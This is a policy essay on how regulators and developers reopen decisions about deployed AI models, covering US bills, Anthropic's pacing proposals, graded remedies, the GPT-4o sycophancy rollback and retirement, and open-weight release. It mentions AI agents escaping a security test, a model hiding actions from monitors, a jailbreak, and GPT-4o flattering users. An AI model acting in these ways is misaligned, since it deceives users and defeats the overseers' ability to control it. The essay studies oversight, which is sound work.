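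The commerce secretary could still have issued a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. Anthropic would have received written reasons and a description of what it had to do, which it badly needed in June. But the formal protections would have come too late. If the company had requested a hearing on the first day, the decision would have been due after 30 days, but the real controls ended after 18. It also couldn't normally have gone to court before a final order, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional.

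The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the export-control order, but an official could claim to be acting on a lesser danger, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, and argue that the rule doesn't apply. The government might then be freer to use export law when its safety case was weak.

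The AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed an order against Fable 5 on the known facts. Nobody died, the model didn't resist a shutdown, and a jailbreak by researchers looks like the kind of testing the bill excludes. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the problems of both the Fable 5 episode and the Hugging Face break-in. It is doubtful that the bill would cover even the break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out.

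The bills differ most clearly in the case of Heron, because researchers discovered its ability to attack water plants before anyone had used it to cause harm. The commerce secretary could reasonably call that a present catastrophic risk and act within days. The homeland security secretary would have to wait for an attack that killed ten people or did $100 million in damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act, however, sets a very low threshold for minor misbehaviour. The government can use its power under the Act if a model hides any "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system, however little harm results. A coding agent that concealed a trivial mistake in a log might qualify. The response must be proportionate, so the government couldn't easily justify a shutdown, but the company would still have to deal with an order that has no end date.

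The drafters could close the gap with wording already in the bill. Under the bill, the secretary must consider requiring companies to have graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. If the same evidence allowed the secretary to give an order, the bill would cover Heron. It would then need an expiry date and a burden of proof like those in the FRONTIER Act, because a claim of credible risk is easier to invent than a claim of ten deaths. The FRONTIER Act could in turn adopt the other bill's early access to a court.

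Saparning would put the burden on the developer. Under his certificate scheme, each safety score comes with a range of uncertainty, and for critical infrastructure even the bottom of that range must be above the threshold. The water-plant finding would make Heron's risk score less certain, so Heron could lose its certificate before anyone had confirmed the result. This is reasonable for a new product that nobody depends on yet, but it would give a rival's unconfirmed report a great deal of power over a product that hospitals already use.

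### Amodei's plan and its critics

The emergency powers in both bills mostly apply after someone has found a danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would also slow companies down while they look for dangers. His essay of 30 November 2026, covered for Axios by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, sets out five principles for legislation. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

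The evaluators matter most for reopening decisions. They couldn't have made Heron's discovery because the tools for it didn't exist yet, but they would know if an engineer had tried a similar experiment and left the result out of the file. They could also notice if the company was avoiding tests that might produce bad news.

Amodei also wants a fixed wait before a new frontier model may help to build the next one. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the wait proposed for the law is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If half of a model's remaining problems came to light within 60 days, at a constant rate, about 15% would come to light within 14 days and 65% within 90. The real shares would probably be lower, because fewer people would be using the model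 during the wait.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier essay in September on the grounds that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic's 14-day wait is some evidence for Karpf's view, since the company wants a longer wait but has chosen a much shorter one while its competitors have none. Amodei would presumably agree that this is why a law is necessary.

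Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had attacked the plan from the other side as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. That danger is real if small developers face the same costs as large ones. Congress could limit it by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act does this with its outside assessments, which would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

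### Who may ask?

The developer usually knows the most about a model and has the most to lose from reopening the decision, so it should be required to report new evidence. It should also be able to ask for a restriction to be lifted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to answer such a request within 14 days.

Employees may know about a problem that their company would rather not report. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities if their job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who saw a test result showing the same danger could have less protection under that law.

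The FRONTIER Act would give independent assessors an unusually strong role at the largest companies. An assessor would have to tell the government within seven days if new information or a newly discovered model ability undermined its earlier finding that a company was controlling its risks. It would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Assessors would therefore have good reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

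The government could also order an extra assessment at any time. A good system needs a way to re-examine a decision without much disruption, and an extra assessment provides one because it doesn't restrict the model while the assessor is working.

Outside researchers found the problem with Heron, and Amazon's researchers found the one with Fable 5. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but a researcher's motives matter little if someone else can reproduce the result. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks. Researchers also need somewhere outside the company to send their results, because a company can decide not to act on a report.

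People affected by a model can rarely provide that kind of evidence. The staff of a water plant may know only that their pumps failed. The NRC lets anyone petition it to change, suspend or revoke a licence, and its staff must consider the request. However, petitioners rarely get everything they ask for, and courts won't normally review a refusal. An AI regulator could accept similar petitions without requiring expert evidence and do the technical work itself. To avoid being overwhelmed by weak petitions, it could reject those that contain nothing new, with a short written reason.

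### Who decides?

Letting many people request a review is much less risky than letting many people restrict a model. Developers should be able to act on their own models immediately, and mostly can. Someone outside the company has to decide on a compulsory restriction, and the first decision may have to come within hours, which rules out a large committee.

Whoever issues an order shouldn't judge the appeal against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would issue the provisional order, choose the hearing officer and make the final decision. The new under secretary for AI security would have to give advice, but the secretary could ignore it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, requests for reconsideration likewise go back to the department that gave the order.

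The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, which would make a corrupt order harder to hide. But a vote in Congress would be too slow and too political to correct a technical mistake about a jailbreak.

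A better arrangement would let the secretary act first but send the evidence straight to CAISI or another technical body, which would have a few days to reproduce the result and compare it with other public models. A judge could then use that finding to decide whether the order should continue. The technical body would need legal protection from the secretary, since CAISI is part of the department that would have issued the order.

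## What can be done after a decision is reopened?

A regulator can only order what a developer is able to do. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to apply a restriction to foreign users alone. When a model runs on the developer's servers, there are usually milder options than a shutdown, but the developer has to build most of them in advance.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

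*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a graded set of remedies for frontier models, adapted from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. Developers can limit who uses a model, how often they use it, what they use it for and which abilities it has, with shutdown as the last resort. They can also combine these limits, for example by letting a hospital keep full access while removing the model's tools for everyone else.

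| Remedy, roughly from mildest to most severe | What the developer needs | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Current contact details and a record of who uses the model for critical work | Hours |
| Change the model's instructions or add a filter | Control over what goes into and comes out of the model | Hours for instructions, days or weeks for a new filter |
| Limit certain users or functions | Verified accounts and a separate switch for each tool | Minutes |
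| Slow access | A count of each customer's requests and an adjustable cap | Minutes |
| Return to an earlier version | A saved version that still works with the current software | About a day |
| Suspend | Control over every server that runs the model, including partners' | Minutes to hours |
| Withdraw for good | The same control, and a replacement for customers | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks |

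The times for giving new instructions and restoring an earlier version come from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, and Anthropic took less than three weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new filter. The other times are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared. They leave out the time needed to find out whether the remedy worked, which can be much longer, as it was with Tesla's Autopilot update.

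Slowing access helps when the harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced scam messages, but does little when one answer is enough to cause harm. None of these remedies can retrieve what a model has already produced. If someone had saved the attack code that Heron wrote, it would still work after a shutdown.

Some failures do their damage before people can meet to discuss them. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They suggest letting software trigger some remedies automatically, with a low threshold for gentle ones such as filtering and a high threshold for shutdown. That seems sensible, because a false alarm that briefly slows a service does much less harm than one that switches it off.

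Parts of this approach are now in use or in draft law. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service notify customers before they retire a model, and that Google's cloud service has special procedures for revoking access to some of Anthropic's most capable models. The notice rules are mostly for orderly retirements and would help little in an emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act, still before the US House of Representatives, borrows the paper's term for its graduated measures. These could include slowing a model, disabling an ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. As drafted, the bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it probably would not cover a developer that only publishes a model's parameters.

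### How OpenAI took back an update

OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had made the model flatter users, shows how fast a prepared developer can undo a decision. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

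The automated tests and the small user trial had looked good, but the trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery, and the release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI followed the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

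OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of watching early use and reading feedback, staff concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed its instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The full correction took about two days after staff recognised the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using the product each week.

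OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates first.

It helped that OpenAI had replaced the previous version only days earlier. Going back is harder with AI agents, which may have stored new memories in a format that the old version can't read. Restoring the old version also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending emails. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the whole recovery procedure beforehand and placing stricter controls on irreversible actions.

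### What users lost with GPT-4o

Ten months later, many users of the same model were fighting to keep it. OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and after protests, brought it back within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

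In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and 27% described emotional attachment. One user who relied on GPT-4o in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Lai considers the loss of choice a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest.

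For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said no alternative was as good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

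These posts can't show how common such losses were, because both researchers found them by searching for a protest hashtag, and Lai's came from only 381 accounts. The posts do show that withdrawing a model can harm people personally as well as financially, and that a newer model doesn't automatically replace an old one.

Users' attachment to a model can also be a reason to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for product reasons, then restored it after users protested. If it had withdrawn the model because people relied on it in unhealthy ways, the protests might have been just as strong and the case for restoring it much weaker.

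### When others depend on the model

An AI system gets harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A hospital that has used Heron for eight months may have connected it to patient records, a software firm may have built its only product on it, and a benefits office may no longer have enough staff to process claims by hand.

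A company can satisfy every rule about safe and fair AI and still have no rehearsed way to work without its supplier. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, contrasts those rules with British rules for financial firms, which must set a limit on how long each important service can be down and show that they can stay within it during a severe but plausible disruption. The same approach would suit hospitals. If a clinic can tolerate four hours without its triage software, two weeks' notice of a planned retirement is plenty, but an order with a 90-minute deadline requires a backup ready to run.

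The choice of backup matters too. After the Fable 5 order, Forrester's *Total Recall* warned companies against relying on a single supplier for a frontier model and against switching to a foreign one, which has its own political risks. Another model from the same developer would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed online, but it wouldn't help if a regulator suspended the whole company. A backup could also answer on time but make more mistakes, so staff need to check its answers as well as its availability.

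O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first and requiring them to keep a fallback. They also want contracts to allow emergency restrictions, since a promise of constant service could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

In an emergency, giving notice also lets attackers know how long they have left. Phased limits can reduce this problem. Within minutes, Heron's developer could switch off the tools needed for the water-plant attack. It could stop accepting new customers the same day and let hospitals continue with text-only record-keeping for another month. This works only if the danger and the useful work depend on different functions. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between preventing the danger and preserving the useful work.

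Removing a model doesn't correct its past decisions. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that organisations need a plan for what a withdrawn system leaves behind, including biased decisions and work that still depends on it. If a city withdraws a faulty benefits tool, somebody still has to find the people it wrongly refused.

### Open-weight models

A developer loses most of these remedies once it publishes a model's parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could take back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI can't take back gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

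The developer can publish a warning, but it may not know who has a copy of the model. It can also release a repaired version, but this protects only those who choose to install it. Users can delete a filter that runs alongside the model and train away refusals built into the model itself. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

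Later action can still reach four things:

- **Hosts.** Download sites can remove the model, and cloud companies can refuse to run it.
- **Users.** A government can warn against the model, bar its own agencies from using it or prosecute people who misuse it.
- **Sales.** Regulators can restrict products that contain it.
- **Future versions.** The developer can make its next model safer, or keep it closed.

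These measures would stop many ordinary companies but would be less effective against an attacker who has a copy of the model and suitable hardware. The largest models need a lot of computing power, so pressure on cloud companies could stop some people who can't afford their own machines. But the attackers most able to damage a power grid may also be able to afford those machines.

The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models contains an explicit disclaimer that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Officials could still use other powers. They had earlier considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They had also considered trade restrictions and an official warning. The disclaimer matters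 less than it would for a hosted model, since no order could recall the copies of an open one. But it leaves the framework with no way to act against hosts, which is one of the few useful steps left.

### The case for publishing, and the replies

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a full account of the benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and do safety research that requires access to the parameters. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model, and defenders can study attacks without relying on a few American companies. Open models also spread power and increase competition. (Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so it has a stake in this argument.)

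Because an open model can't be recalled, it is also a good backup for anyone worried about dependence. A hospital with its own copy can't lose the model because of a government order or a developer's product plans.

One reply is that most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. A weaker model can summarise patient records, and a developer can give selected researchers deeper access to a stronger one. Tse and colleagues themselves want stricter limits before an open release than before a hosted one, because the developer can't rely on applying controls later.

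Defenders can answer that withholding one model achieves little if others offer the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a test of marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to existing danger. In an example from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risks, and other leading open models did about as well. By that measure, its release added little risk. But the best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so a series of releases that each add little risk can still add up to a serious danger.

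The short lag between closed models and comparable open ones also limits what recalling a closed model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put this lag at less than a year. If a regulator withdrew Heron, an open model with similar abilities might appear within months. That delay could still be useful if the water plants used it to repair their systems.

Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so there is less for users to unlock. This has worked fairly well for some biological topics, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It looks less promising for Heron, because defenders against computer attacks need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

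### Keeping remedies available

A duty to reopen a decision is only as useful as the remedies still available when the evidence arrives. Heron's regulator could learn about the water-plant attack in month eight whether the model was hosted or open. It could have a hosted model's tools switched off that day, but if the model was open, it could do little more than warn the plants and put pressure on hosts.

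Staged release keeps the stronger remedies available for longer. A developer can open a closed model later, but it can't close an open one.

| Stage | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Stop all use, with no outside customers affected |
| Hosted access for selected partners | Cut off any partner, while few people depend on the model |
| Hosted access for the public | Use every remedy in the first table, at a cost that grows with dependence |
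| Copies for selected institutions | Demand deletion under a contract, which is hard to verify |
| Published parameters | Warn users, ask hosts to remove the model and change the next version |

Like a challenge window, a hosted stage would catch more problems the faster they come to light. If problems are discovered at a constant rate, a one-year stage would catch more than 98% of the remaining ones before publication if the median time to discovery were 60 days, but only 27% if it were 2.2 years, as with the cancer drugs. A hosted stage also can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model freely, so the developer has to test that separately by trying to remove the model's safeguards.

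Waiting to publish is a burden on researchers and on hospitals that need a local copy. It may also achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model first. But a fixed 90-day stage would have released Heron's parameters five months before anyone knew about the attack, so tying publication partly to evidence would be better than relying on a date alone. For example, once the attack was known, the developer could wait until the water plants and power grids had repaired the flaws that Heron found. Those repairs would still protect them after anyone could download the model.
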